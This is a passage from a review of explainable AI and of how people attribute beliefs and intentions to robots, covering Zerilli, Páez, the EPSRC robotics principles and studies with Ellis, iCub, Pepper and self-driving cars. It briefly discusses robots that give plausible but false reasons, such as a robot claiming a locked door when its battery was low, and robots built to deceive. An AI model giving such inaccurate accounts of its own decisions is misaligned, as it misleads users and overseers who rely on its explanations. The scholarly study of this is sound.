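He gives two arguments for accepting explanations of this kind. One is that the machine is doing a person's job, so an explanation that would be good enough from a person should be good enough from the machine, unless there is a special reason to ask for more. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, people ask for the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the councillors, not for scans of their brains.

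The other argument does not depend on the comparison with people. A short explanation lets someone understand why the machine acted. She can check the explanation by using it to make predictions, because the factors it cites should lead to the same decision if the case came up again. Prediction alone would not be enough, since someone with a copy of the network could predict its every output without knowing why it produced them.

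Neither argument shows that the explanation has to mention beliefs. Zerilli discusses a network that researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies. Using LIME, a technique that varies parts of an input to see which ones affect the output, they found that the network was relying on snow, because the wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow. Zerilli calls this "a very pure case of intentional explanation" and describes it as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. But "the network answers 'wolf' when there is snow in the picture" supports the same predictions and is open to the same criticism, that snow is not a feature of wolves. Zerilli accepts that explanations that don't mention beliefs may do just as well if they are short and predict accurately. So his argument supports short, predictive explanations, whether or not they are worded in terms of beliefs and desires.

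A more serious objection is that an explanation can predict well while being wrong about what the network did. Zerilli describes a risk model that uses criminal history and age, but not race. Because both are correlated with race in most data, an explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately. He thinks this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, since it would reflect a real correlation. But the error could weaken a prisoner's appeal. If she complained that the model had used her race, the authorities could answer that nobody had entered it. Her real complaint would be that the model used proxies for race, and she could learn this only from a faithful explanation.

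He accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation. For example, a medical system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. Knowing that the system relies on this correlation doesn't tell a doctor what to make of it. The likely cause is that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, but someone has to look beyond the system's "beliefs" to find that out. He also accepts that engineers may need to understand a system in detail to repair it.

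### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

The comparison with human decision-makers goes back to *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). In it, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worried that critics were holding automated decisions to an unrealistic standard, possibly because the critics overestimated how transparent human decisions are. People often decide on a hunch and find reasons for it afterwards.

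In an experiment that supports this view of human reasons, participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Peters (2022) reports in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses findings like this to argue that people are about as opaque as neural networks.

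Peters thinks this comparison overlooks what people do after they have given a reason. Suppose a manager says that she turned down an applicant for lack of experience. Even if she made up this reason after the fact, she has now committed herself to it and may try to apply the same standard to the next applicant. Her colleagues can then predict her decisions better. AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves in this way. LIME, for example, fits a second, simpler model to a network's decisions, but nothing in that process makes the network's later decisions fit the explanation. Peters worries that people will nevertheless expect a machine's decisions to fit its stated reasons, as they rightly expect of one another. He claims only that self-regulation sometimes makes human decisions more transparent than a machine's.

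In the terms used earlier, Peters has found a failure to match in behaviour. A defender of Zerilli could answer that a network with fixed settings doesn't need to commit itself to anything, because it will treat the same case the same way tomorrow and reviewers can test its explanations on new cases. This is a good answer as long as the explanations pass the test. If they fail, the manager can change how she makes decisions to fit what she said, but the network will carry on as before until someone retrains or replaces it.

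Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, so they at least give their reasons in good faith. This assumption is reasonable for a program that scores prisoners. But Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, points out that researchers have already built robots capable of deception, so it does not extend to machines in general.

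Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue for a double standard. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithmic decisions need to be more transparent than human ones. For example, they think that when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, nobody can understand its behaviour without an explanation of its design. Zerilli also accepts that malfunctions may call for detailed knowledge of the system, so the two sides partly agree on this point. Günther and Kasirzadeh also suggest, without developing the idea, that a double standard might be justified because people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection and machines do not.

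The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports one research team's view that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only think we understand may harm society. The magazine accepts this but stresses that the algorithm must actually be more accurate, which has to be shown separately for hiring, healthcare and punishment.

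An article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, also makes a legal argument for keeping the human standard. If a public agency has to explain a decision in the same way whether or not it used AI, it remains fully responsible for that decision, and people can question it in ordinary language. But the agency then gives the reasons, so the AI doesn't need to explain itself in terms of beliefs and desires and only has to give officials enough information to answer honestly.

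### Robots that are easy to read and robots that are transparent

Páez asks whether engineers should encourage people to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to robots, and he calls such attribution "robot mindreading". In 2020, he thought there was too little evidence to say whether people really do this or whether it makes them trust robots more, but he sees a drawback even if both are true.

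Páez distinguishes two kinds of trust. A companion robot that seems kind and attentive may win a person's emotional trust. Transparency leads to what he calls objective trust, which comes from knowing that the robot's decisions are warranted. He argues that the features that help with one tend to get in the way of the other. Some researchers, for instance, have programs generate the reasons a person might give for the same action, whatever actually produced it. These reasons are easy to follow, but Páez says the researchers have in a sense made "lying robots". A live diagram of the robot's software may show how it decides, but makes it hard to think of the robot as having a mind like ours.

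Páez thinks the choice between the two should depend on how useful each is to the people involved and how much harm the robot could do. A lonely patient may get a lot out of talking to a companion robot without wanting to know how it chooses its words. Her doctors need to know more because they have to make sure the robot isn't harming her mental health. A developer trying to fix the robot gets nothing from imagining that it has feelings. Páez says there is no formula for weighing usefulness against risk when they conflict.

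Páez considers an objection from the philosophy of testimony. We usually believe what people tell us without asking for proof, and could hardly communicate otherwise, so perhaps we are equally entitled to accept the reasons a robot gives, unless they are obviously false or make no sense. He replies that this is not enough in law, finance or medicine, where people need the stated reasons to match the process that led to the decision. If the delivery robot takes the long corridor because its battery is low but says that the door was locked, it does little harm when it is carrying stationery. When it is carrying blood to an operating theatre, the staff need to know that its battery is low.

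Páez explicitly does not claim that this is a conflict of principle, and the delivery robot shows why. When its route planner uses the stored entry "door locked", the sentence "I thought the door was locked" is both easy to understand and accurate about what changed the route. An engineer can inspect the entry on a screen while the person waiting for the parcel hears the sentence.

Páez makes the conflict look sharper than it is. He applies Langley and colleagues' term "explainable agency" to robots whose explanations aren't meant to represent their inner states. But Langley and colleagues want the explanations to draw on the agent's record of its own decisions, so their proposal tries to explain the agent in terms people understand while staying true to how it decided. This is harder with a neural network, where engineers may not be able to find anything that corresponds to an entry in such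 a record. That is a limit on what they can currently build or discover, though, and it could change.

A true conflict would arise if a robot were useful only because someone believed something false about it. If a patient finds a robot comforting only because she thinks it loves her, any honest explanation of the robot will take away that comfort. But it isn't clear how often people depend on such beliefs. Páez himself says that people are usually well aware that a robot has no feelings or desires, even when they talk as if it did. People cry over characters in novels without thinking they exist, and a patient may similarly enjoy a robot's company without thinking it loves her.

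### Keeping the machine visible

Others begin from the risk of deception. In 2011, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research, published principles of robotics. Under the fourth, robots are "manufactured artefacts", designers should not make them deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". The accompanying text, which Páez quotes, allows a robot to give an impression of real intelligence sometimes, as long as anyone who owns or deals with it can find out what it really is.

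Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, think the principle is too weak. As worded, it would let a manufacturer put a manual online and leave users to find, read and understand it, which many elderly people could not do. They want the robot itself to provide the information while it is running. Users should be able to ask for an accurate account of its capabilities, goals, progress towards those goals, sensor readings and reliability, and of anything unexpected that has happened.

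Their main argument for this is about trust calibration. An elderly patient who is afraid of a care robot may keep it away and miss her treatment, while one who trusts it too much may go on using it after it has broken down. Drawing on earlier work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, they add that people need a mental model of the robot and an awareness of its limitations to calibrate their trust. Early findings in *What does the robot think?* (2016) suggest that making a robot's choice of actions visible can help people understand it more accurately.

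Bridewell cites *Why is my robot behaving like that?* for the link between trust calibration and folk-psychological explanations. The paper says that trust calibration matters and requires people to understand the robot, but it never says that explanations have to mention beliefs, desires or intentions. It uses "mental model" to mean the user's picture of the robot, not a picture of the robot as having a mind. Its list of things to report includes goals, which people can easily hear as desires, but also sensor readings and reliability. The citation is fair if Bridewell meant it only to explain what trust calibration is, but it is not evidence that the explanations must be folk-psychological.

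One objection is that people can't use so much information. Theodorou and colleagues note that a robot may make many decisions a second. They also note that in one study, people without technical training neither understood nor remembered sensor information, although they could grasp basic ideas about machine learning. They propose letting people choose the level of detail. A developer could trace each step that led to an action, while someone waiting for a parcel might see only a bar showing how much of the journey was left.

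This is a sensible reply, but it weakens the contrast with folk psychology. The more detail a designer leaves out, the closer the robot's report comes to "I am taking the parcel to room 12", which sounds like a person stating an intention. The fourth principle does not rule out such a sentence, though it would rule out using it to make a confused patient think the robot is a person.

Another objection is that some robots may be less useful if their nature is visible. Theodorou and colleagues agree that this could happen with a companion robot for children, but they say that designers who hide its nature for this reason exploit children's feelings and disregard the EPSRC principles. They leave open how to weigh usefulness against transparency, the question Páez takes up.

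In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, a later version of their paper, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) consider robots that warn people when their own behaviour is abnormal. Such a warning might only replace one black box with another, since nothing guarantees that a robot will recognise its mistakes. But recognising a fault is often easier than diagnosing it. A delivery robot could detect that its sensor readings don't fit its map and report this without identifying the cause. The person waiting for the parcel would then have good reason to check on the robot, even though it had told her nothing about its beliefs or intentions.

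### What listeners add to an explanation

Even a plain report can mislead people if they read more into it than it says. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, therefore judge an explanation by what the listener takes from it. Unlike Zerilli, who is concerned with whether a decision was justified, they are concerned with how it came about. They call an explanation successful if it leaves the listener with a coherent understanding, meaning one that isn't contradicted by anything she later sees the machine do. On this view, faithfulness is useful because it can help make her understanding coherent, but it isn't necessary.

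They argue that people understand behaviour through a few kinds of cause, and they illustrate these with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made the car misread a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so it drove too fast, hit a bump that it could not detect, and left the road. The explanation has four parts:

- The internal representation is how the car took the world to be, with a speed limit of 50.
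- The representation causes are what led it to take the world that way, including the sign and the debris.
- The external cause is the bump, which contributed to the crash without affecting how the car represented anything.
- The contrast case is what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

The first three correspond roughly to Malle's reasons, causal histories of reasons and enabling factors. When an explanation leaves out one of the parts, listeners tend to fill it in themselves and may get it wrong.

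One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen even when the explanation is true. A program classifies animals in photographs as carnivores or non-carnivores. Given a photograph of a cat, it answers "carnivore". An explanation method examines the program's internal state and reports that the program represented the concept "whiskers". The program had mistaken some long blades of grass in the background for whiskers, but the cat has whiskers too, so the person reading the explanation naturally assumes that the program detected those.

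Suppose the next photograph shows a tortoise in long grass. Since a tortoise has no whiskers, the reader expects the program to answer "non-carnivore", but the grass leads it to answer "carnivore" again. Her understanding proves incoherent, although the explanation included no claim that the cat's whiskers caused anything. It described the internal representation but not its cause. If it had added that the program classified the grass as whiskers, she could have predicted the mistake.

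The explanation may also leave out what the program would have answered if it had not detected whiskers. A program can represent whiskers without using them to decide, in which case the answer would have been the same either way. Some methods test for this by removing the concept from the program's internal state and checking whether the answer changes.

According to Jacovi and colleagues, people can recover from such mistakes. A contradiction shows the reader that she needs to revise her understanding, and she can ask for more explanations and try more photographs until she finds no more contradictions. They accept that she can't go on forever, and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough.

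But a false theory can survive a long search. The reader might look at a thousand photographs of cats indoors without finding a reason to doubt her theory about whiskers. The contradiction appears only in an unusual case, and with a medical program or a self-driving car, someone could get hurt in that case. Jacovi and colleagues could reply that regulators should demand a longer search where more is at stake. They could also point out that faithfulness is hard to achieve, since an explanation of a neural network that is both completely faithful and readable is probably too much to ask for. These replies are fair, but they don't help with a mistake that nobody thinks to look for. A faithful report that the program relies on blades of grass would reveal the problem even if nobody came across the tortoise.

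The example also may not depend much on folk psychology. The reader could make the same mistake while thinking of the program as a mere machine, just as someone can blame the wrong part for a car's rattle. She lacks a piece of causal information. Jacovi and colleagues assume for the sake of their case studies that people see the program as an actor with internal representations, and they work out what an imaginary reader would infer. They predict where explanations are likely to mislead people, but they do not test those predictions on people.

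Even if people see a machine as an actor, designers don't have to encourage this. The paper lists three ways to deal with the tendency to see human qualities in machines. Designers can adapt the machine to the tendency, limit it by telling people what the machine can do, or try to remove it by making clear that the machine has no mind. The first is close to Bridewell's proposal and the last to the fourth EPSRC principle. Coherence is the test in each case, so the choice depends on which leaves people with the fewest false expectations.

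### Which kind of match each position requires

None of these positions requires a machine to explain itself in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They differ more over whether the machine must behave as an explanation leads people to expect, and whether the explanation must correspond to something inside the machine.

| Position | Match in wording | Match in behaviour | Match in mechanism |
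|---|---|---|---|
| Zerilli | Permits it, as one way to keep explanations short | Requires that the explanation predict what the machine does | Does not usually require it |
| Páez | Permits it where the benefits outweigh the risks | Sets no separate requirement | Requires stated reasons to match the actual process when much is at stake |
| Theodorou and colleagues | Permit it, but reject wording that hides the machine's nature | Set no separate requirement | Require it for anything the robot reports, such as a goal |
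| Jacovi and colleagues | Permit it, along with wording that discourages talk of minds | Require that the machine not contradict what people infer | Do not require it, but think it can help |

The requirement about mechanism is weaker than Bridewell's demand that a machine have something that functions as an intention. Páez and Theodorou et al. require only that the machine's account of itself be accurate, so a robot can meet the requirement by claiming less. If it has no lasting commitment to reach room 12, it can report that room 12 is its current destination and that a new request will replace it.

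## How people explain robots in their own words

The argument for making machines fit folk psychology assumes that people regard many machines as intentional agents. Researchers have tested this mostly on humanoid robots. The most direct method is to ask people why a robot did something, and De Graaf and Malle (2019) studied such explanations in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*. Wykowska (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, reports their finding that people describe a robot's behaviour much as they would a person's, especially in treating it as intentional.

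Thellman and de Graaf cite the same study as evidence that people spontaneously use the tools of folk psychology to explain robots. These tools are the choices in Malle's scheme, such as whether to give a reason or a cause, and whether to include a mental verb. People could use all of these tools to explain robots but use some more or less often than when they explain each other.

Many other researchers give participants ready-made explanations to rate or choose between. This makes the answers easier to compare but also dependent on which explanations the researchers offer.

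### A person and a robot in the same kitchen

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 Swedish-speaking university students a questionnaire about a character called Ellis. Its photographs showed Ellis as a person to 47 students and as a humanoid robot to the other 43. The captions described four desirable behaviours (mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, getting a tip from the dinner guests and being happy to be in the kitchen) and four undesirable ones (lying about having cooked the dinner, burning the cake, breaking a glass and being frustrated over cooking).

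The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was on a seven-point scale. They then rated how plausible seven causes were: a conscious goal, an action, an outcome, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state, a disposition, and a feature of someone or something nearby. The researchers took these causes from the model in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*.

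On average, the students rated the behaviour about equally intentional whether Ellis was a person (4.14) or a robot (4.16). They thought the robot had somewhat less control over what it did (4.08 against 4.61), and much less over lying and being happy. Their ratings of the causes differed significantly in only 12 of the 58 comparisons the paper reports (though seven causes and eight behaviours make 56). The other ratings may still have differed, because with fewer than 50 students in each group, only fairly large differences would be significant. The smallest significant difference was about half a standard deviation.

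Nine of the 12 differences concerned goals and dispositions. The students thought a disposition explained the person's behaviour better than the robot's in five of the eight cases. But the Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean a personality trait, so the students may have been unwilling to say that a robot has a personality.

The students also found a goal a more plausible explanation for undesirable behaviour in the robot than in the person. For burning the cake, the average rating out of 7 was 2.3 for the robot and 1.4 for the person. The students mostly doubted that the robot meant to burn the cake, but they were less sure of it than with the person. The researchers suggest that people see robots as more inclined to behave badly on purpose. Their averages imply that the students rated undesirable behaviour as more intentional in the robot (about 3.3 against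 2.9), although one passage of their results states the opposite. The students may have thought that a robot does whatever someone programmed it to do, which leaves less room for accidents.

Thellman and colleagues also found that the students agreed with one another almost as closely about the robot as about the person. They concluded that the students were "highly confident" in treating the robot as an intentional system, but they did not ask the students how confident they were. Their measure of agreement describes how stable the group's average is, and an average of more than 40 people can be very stable even if individuals differ a good deal.

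A more serious problem is that none of the seven causes was mechanical. A student who thought the robot broke the glass because its gripper failed could only give every cause a low rating or choose "uncontrollable event". Some captions also implied an intention, such as the one saying that Ellis "lies about having cooked the dinner", since lying involves meaning to deceive someone. The study shows that people can apply folk psychology to a robot without much difficulty when a researcher invites them to, but not that they would choose it over a mechanical explanation.

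### Choosing between a mind and a mechanism

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) did offer participants a mechanical explanation in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, which introduced the iCub questionnaire that includes the photographs of the robot looking at coins. Each of the 34 scenarios has three photographs and two explanations, one mechanistic and one mentalistic, meaning that it explains the robot's behaviour by mental states. The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic).

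The average was 40.73, so people leaned slightly towards the mechanistic explanations. The researchers report that this was significantly above zero, but that means little, because random answers would average about 50. The differences between scenarios are better evidence. The average ranged from 10 in the most mechanistic scenario to 78 in the most mentalistic, so people were clearly responding to what they saw. Among the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanistic explanations overall and 27 towards mentalistic ones. Their answers tended to fall near either end of the slider, so an average of about 40 doesn't mean that the typical participant was undecided.

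A score of 40 is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score a human being. Marchesi and colleagues tried to find out by replacing iCub with a person, but participants found the person in the photographs robotic and the task very strange, partly because hardly anyone explains a person's behaviour by the calibration of motors. Wykowska, one of the researchers, later cited the study as showing that people explain human behaviour in mental terms more often than a robot's, but the study did not make that comparison.

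The mechanistic sentences also proved less mechanistic than intended. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, near the middle of the scale. The researchers then rewrote 15 of the pairs.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the scenarios to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together. These formed two groups, one showing iCub interacting with people, with an average score of 51, and one showing it alone, with an average of 31. A second sample of 135 French speakers gave similar averages of 49 and 28. The 2019 scores show the same pattern, although the researchers did not notice it at the time. People leaned towards the mentalistic explanation in 8 of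 the 13 scenarios that showed iCub with people, but in only 1 of the other 21.

Spatola and colleagues suggest that people think about mental states to deal with the greater complexity of social situations. But the wording of the sentences might also explain the difference. In one scenario, participants chose whether to say that iCub briefly lost its balance or that it was trying to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards. Cheating makes a better story for a picture with cards and an opponent. The researchers acknowledge that such sentences differ in more than whether they mention a mind, since cheating is also morally wrong.

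They also acknowledge that the slider puts mentalistic and mechanistic explanations at opposite ends, though the two may not be opposites. Someone watching the delivery robot turn back could think both that its sensor returned "locked" and that it believed the door was locked. She would have to leave the slider in the middle, as if she had no opinion.

People who enjoy demanding thinking tended to give slightly more mentalistic explanations of robots (correlations of 0.22 and 0.26). This counts against the idea that people talk about robots' minds only because they don't make the effort to find a better explanation. In the introduction, the researchers predicted that these people would prefer mechanistic explanations, which the researchers regarded as more accurate for a robot. In the discussion, however, they present the opposite result as what the theory predicted.

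### The robot and the two cups

None of these questionnaires asked people to predict what the robot would do next, as a false-belief task would. In the standard version, a character sees an object put in one place, and someone else moves it while she is away. The participant must say where the character will look for it. Answering correctly requires going by where the character believes the object is rather than where it is. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, recommend such tasks for research on robots because they link people's predictions to the mental states they attribute to robots.

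The experiment with Pepper and the two cups used a task of this kind. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) appears to be a fuller report of the same experiment rather than a replication, since the design, the number of participants and the percentage are the same.

In the video, the person distracted Pepper and moved the ball twice. If Pepper had beliefs only about the ball, it would look where it last saw the ball go, but if it realised that the person was trying to trick it, it might work out that the ball had moved. Nineteen per cent of participants predicted that Pepper would find the ball, and the researchers inferred from this that those participants credited it with a belief about being deceived.

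One prediction is weak evidence that all the participants attributed a belief about deception. Some may have assumed that Pepper had a sensor that could detect the ball through a cup. Others may have answered from their own knowledge of where the ball was, as young children do in false-belief tasks. With only two cups, some could also have been guessing.

The participants then played a game with a virtual version of Pepper, and those who had expected it to find the ball were less willing to accept its unfair offers. But when asked directly, they did not rate Pepper's ability to reason about other minds differently from the other participants. Seeing Pepper pick the right cup changed what people said about its reasoning but not how they played. So people's opinions of a robot's mind may be a poor guide to how they will treat it.

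This is weak evidence that mistaken attributions do harm. Nineteen per cent of 155 is only about 30 people, and rejecting an unfair offer isn't obviously a mistake, whatever the person believes about the robot making it.

### When the question suggests the answer

People's answers about robots' minds depend a good deal on how researchers ask. Thellman and Ziemke describe an experiment in which people could say that a robot either "identified" or "knew" the location of a box, and they preferred the first. In another study, people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms but might then deny that it had a mind when asked directly.

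Researchers also disagree about which mental states people are willing to attribute to robots. One team found that people credit robots with memory and planning but not with fear, pain or pleasure. Another found that it depends on whether the state feels good or bad, so people will say a robot sees red or smells a banana but not that it is in pain. A third found that it depends on the robot's intended purpose. These disagreements matter more for a companion robot than for the delivery robot, whose reasons for taking the corridor don't include feelings.

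Asking people what a robot thinks may suggest to them that it thinks. An analysis of many false-belief studies found that children did about equally well whether they were asked where someone thinks an object is or where she will look for it. That result may not apply to questions about robots, because nobody doubts that a person has beliefs about where things are.

A better questionnaire would help, but researchers have not settled on one. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed 501 papers in search of valid and reliable questionnaires about the minds of humanoid robots, but included only 11 and found no standard measure. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), experts from several disciplines recommend a shared set of terms because the existing terminology is inconsistent. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke's systematic review, *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022), also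 found that studies differ considerably in how they describe and investigate the subject. Results from measures as different as a plausibility rating, a position on a slider and a guess about a ball can't simply be combined.

Some researchers have used measures that don't rely on words. People watching a robot reach for something look at its goal before the movement ends, which suggests that they see the movement as directed at that goal. Brain imaging has given conflicting results. Wykowska describes an experiment in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program, and only the human activated the brain areas associated with thinking about other minds. But another team found that the mirror neuron system, which responds both when we act and when we watch someone else act, responded similarly to human and robot actions as long as the same action was not repeated too often.

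These findings may not contradict each other, because someone can follow a robot's hand towards a glass without thinking about what the robot believes. The task may also matter. Thellman and colleagues point out that one negative result came from rock-paper-scissors, a relatively simple game that gives people little reason to wonder about an opponent's beliefs.

### Talking about beliefs without believing in them

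When someone says that a robot thinks the door is locked, she may not mean that it really has thoughts. Thellman and Ziemke compare this to watching Donald Duck, who is plainly angry when chipmunks steal his popcorn, although nobody thinks he has a mind. They therefore distinguish between four questions:

- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people attribute to robots?
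- Does attributing mental states help people predict what robots will do?

The questionnaires about Ellis and iCub cover which mental states people attribute to robots. According to Datteri (2025), few studies of human-robot interaction try to find out whether people believe that a robot's mind exists. One reason may be Dennett's influence, since people can take the intentional stance towards a robot without believing that the beliefs they attribute to it are real. On Dennett's view, whether they believe this also makes no difference to what they predict. Two office workers who say that the delivery robot "thinks the door is locked" will both expect it to take the corridor, even if one means it literally and the other means a database entry.

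Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that people's beliefs about whether a robot really has mental states affect how well they predict its behaviour. But what people believe about a robot does seem to affect other responses to it. People tend to look where a face is looking, and in experiments Wykowska reports, this effect depended more on whether participants believed a person or a program controlled the face's eyes than on whether the face was human or robotic. The two office workers might also differ over time. The one who means it literally may expect the robot to mention the locked door to its colleagues, while the other would expect this only if she knew the robots shared a database.

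### Who took part, and which robots they saw

The participants in the questionnaire studies spoke Swedish, Italian or French. The Swedish speakers were university students, and the average age of the French speakers was about 22. Marchesi and colleagues say that cultures may differ in how readily people take the intentional stance towards artefacts. None of these studies compared cultures, so their results can't support a claim about people in general. If people elsewhere more often explain behaviour by someone's role or circumstances, a robot that always reports its beliefs and desires might sound unnatural to them.

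A translated questionnaire would not be enough to find out. The Swedish researchers had to approximate a German word for "personality" and were unsure how their participants had understood it. Words for "believe" and "intend" are likely to cause similar problems. It would be better to let people explain a robot's behaviour in their own language before deciding which categories to use.

Like the participants, the robots were a limited sample. Ellis, iCub and Pepper are all humanoid, and Spatola and colleagues note that they tested only robots with similar, human-like shapes. People may make fewer remarks about the mind of a delivery robot that looks like a box on wheels. Researchers have also asked people to explain autonomous vehicles, which provide another comparison.

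Most participants also had little experience with robots. In the first iCub study, 84 per cent were completely unfamiliar with them. The 17 people with some experience gave slightly more mechanistic answers on average (37 against 42), but the difference was not significant, and the group was too small to rule out a real one. People might describe a robot differently after working next to it for six months and learning some of its routines than they do after seeing it in a photograph.

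### What the robot can perceive

Even people who are good at reasoning about beliefs may attribute the wrong ones to a robot, because they don't know what it can perceive. Thellman and de Graaf call this the perceptual belief problem. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors can't detect glass. A woman who sees it heading for a closed glass door will expect it to stop, because she assumes it knows the door is shut. She reasons correctly from that belief to an action, but the robot doesn't have the belief.

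Thellman and Ziemke imagine someone on a busy street with three robots. One can detect objects behind walls, another can't see through glass, and the third perceives roughly what a person does. To predict the robots' behavior from their beliefs, she would have to keep track of how each one perceives the street. Thellman and Ziemke propose, as a hypothesis to test, that people start from what they themselves can see and then adjust for each robot, which would take effort and lead to mistakes. There is already evidence that people judge what a robot knows partly by its appearance, and that being told its gender or country of origin changes their estimates, although neither has any bearing on its sensors.

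An explanation such as "I can't detect glass" might correct the woman's mistake, and so might a sticker on the robot. As of 2019, Thellman and Ziemke knew of no study that had tested whether telling people about a robot's abilities helps them predict its behaviour more accurately. They wrote that the usefulness of taking the intentional stance towards robots "remains largely unassessed". The studies they reviewed, including those by de Graaf and Malle and by Marchesi's team, had not measured how taking this stance affects people's predictions. Participants in the experiment with Pepper did make a prediction, but the researchers decided what Pepper would do in the video, so the experiment could not show which way of thinking works best with a real robot.

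People use folk psychology to explain robots, but this is no evidence that it works for robots. Thellman and Ziemke quote the psychologist Fritz Heider, who observed that if a man believes the lines in his palm foretell his future, we have to take this belief into account to explain some of his actions. We can do this without believing in palm-reading ourselves. Similarly, designers have good reason to learn how people interpret robots, even when those interpretations are wrong.

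When participants could choose a mechanical explanation of what iCub was doing, they chose it somewhat more often than not, even though most of them knew nothing about robots and had only three photographs to judge from. So the studies also don't show that people need folk psychology to understand robots.

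## Which explanations of machines people rate as better

The argument for fitting machines to folk psychology rests on the assumption that people expect or prefer explanations in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. People may explain a robot's behaviour in these terms without wanting the robot to do the same. Researchers usually test the assumption by giving people several explanations of the same behaviour and asking them to rate each one or choose between them.

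### Fourteen scenes with a blue car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had one group of people write explanations and another group rate them. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one scene, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing.

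In the first study, 54 people each watched seven scenes. The researchers told them where the blue car was going, and called it a "self-driving car" for half of them and simply a "car" for the other half. The participants answered four questions about each scene in their own words:

- What did the car do? (descriptive)
- Why did it take these actions rather than others to reach its goal? (teleological)
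- How did the scene influence it to take these actions? (mechanistic)
- What changes to the scene would make it act differently? (counterfactual)

In the second study, 382 other people each watched one scene and rated 13 of the answers, excluding the plain descriptions. They gave separate ratings for how much each answer concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions; other road users; and the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These last three ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. Participants separately rated whether the answer let people judge when to trust the car. Each of the 986 rated answers received five to seven sets of ratings.

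The researchers used a mixed-effects regression to estimate how much an explanation's rating depended on which question its writer had answered. This method allows for the fact that some people give high marks to everything and some scenes are easier to explain than others. Answers to the teleological question (coefficient 0.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13) and the mechanistic question (0.10, 0.05 to 0.14) scored higher for quality than answers to the counterfactual question. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, well under half a point on a five-point scale. For trust, both coefficients were only 0.04, and the interval for teleological answers included zero.

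### Purposes and influences

People therefore rated answers about what influenced the car as highly as answers about its purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues say in one passage that people like the two kinds equally and in another that they like explanations about purpose best. The coefficients support only the first statement.

The second statement comes from another analysis. The more an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher people rated its quality and the more they thought it helped them judge when to trust the car. This held even for answers to the mechanistic and counterfactual questions. To compare this feature with others, the researchers removed each feature from the statistical model in turn and measured how much worse the model fitted, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower means a better fit. For quality, removing the rating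 for goals worsened the fit more (AIC 14,262) than removing the one for road layout (14,139) or other road users (14,108).

This makes purpose look like the best predictor, but the researchers split mechanistic content into two ratings, road layout and other road users, so removing one left the other in the model. Removing both at once would have been fairer. The same people rated both the content and the quality of each explanation, and someone who likes an explanation may give it high marks for everything.

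Going by the ratings, 73 per cent of the answers combined at least two kinds of explanation. For example, one highly rated answer to the mechanistic question was that the pedestrians influenced the car and that it stopped to let them cross, which also gives a purpose.

In the paper's examples, the influences people cited were pedestrians, road markings and a sharp bend, not sensors or software. In Malle's scheme, "the pedestrians were crossing" could be a belief stated without a mental verb, like "the door was locked", because the car has to detect the pedestrians to stop for them. The researchers acknowledge that participants were explaining what they saw a car do, not the logic of any particular driving system. So the study doesn't show whether people prefer to hear about a car's purposes or how its software works.

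Ratings were also about the same whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data, was 0.02, strong evidence that there was no difference. This suggests that people write much the same explanations for both. However, the raters' questionnaire always referred to a self-driving car, so the study can't show whether people want the same explanations from a machine as from a human driver.

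Writers often mentioned purposes even when asked only for a description. The researchers found phrases such as "wait to" and "to let" in 138 of 361 descriptions, and took this as a sign that people naturally adopt the intentional stance. But these writers already knew the car's destination and were answering a question about its goal at the same time.

### When people prefer "if" to "because"

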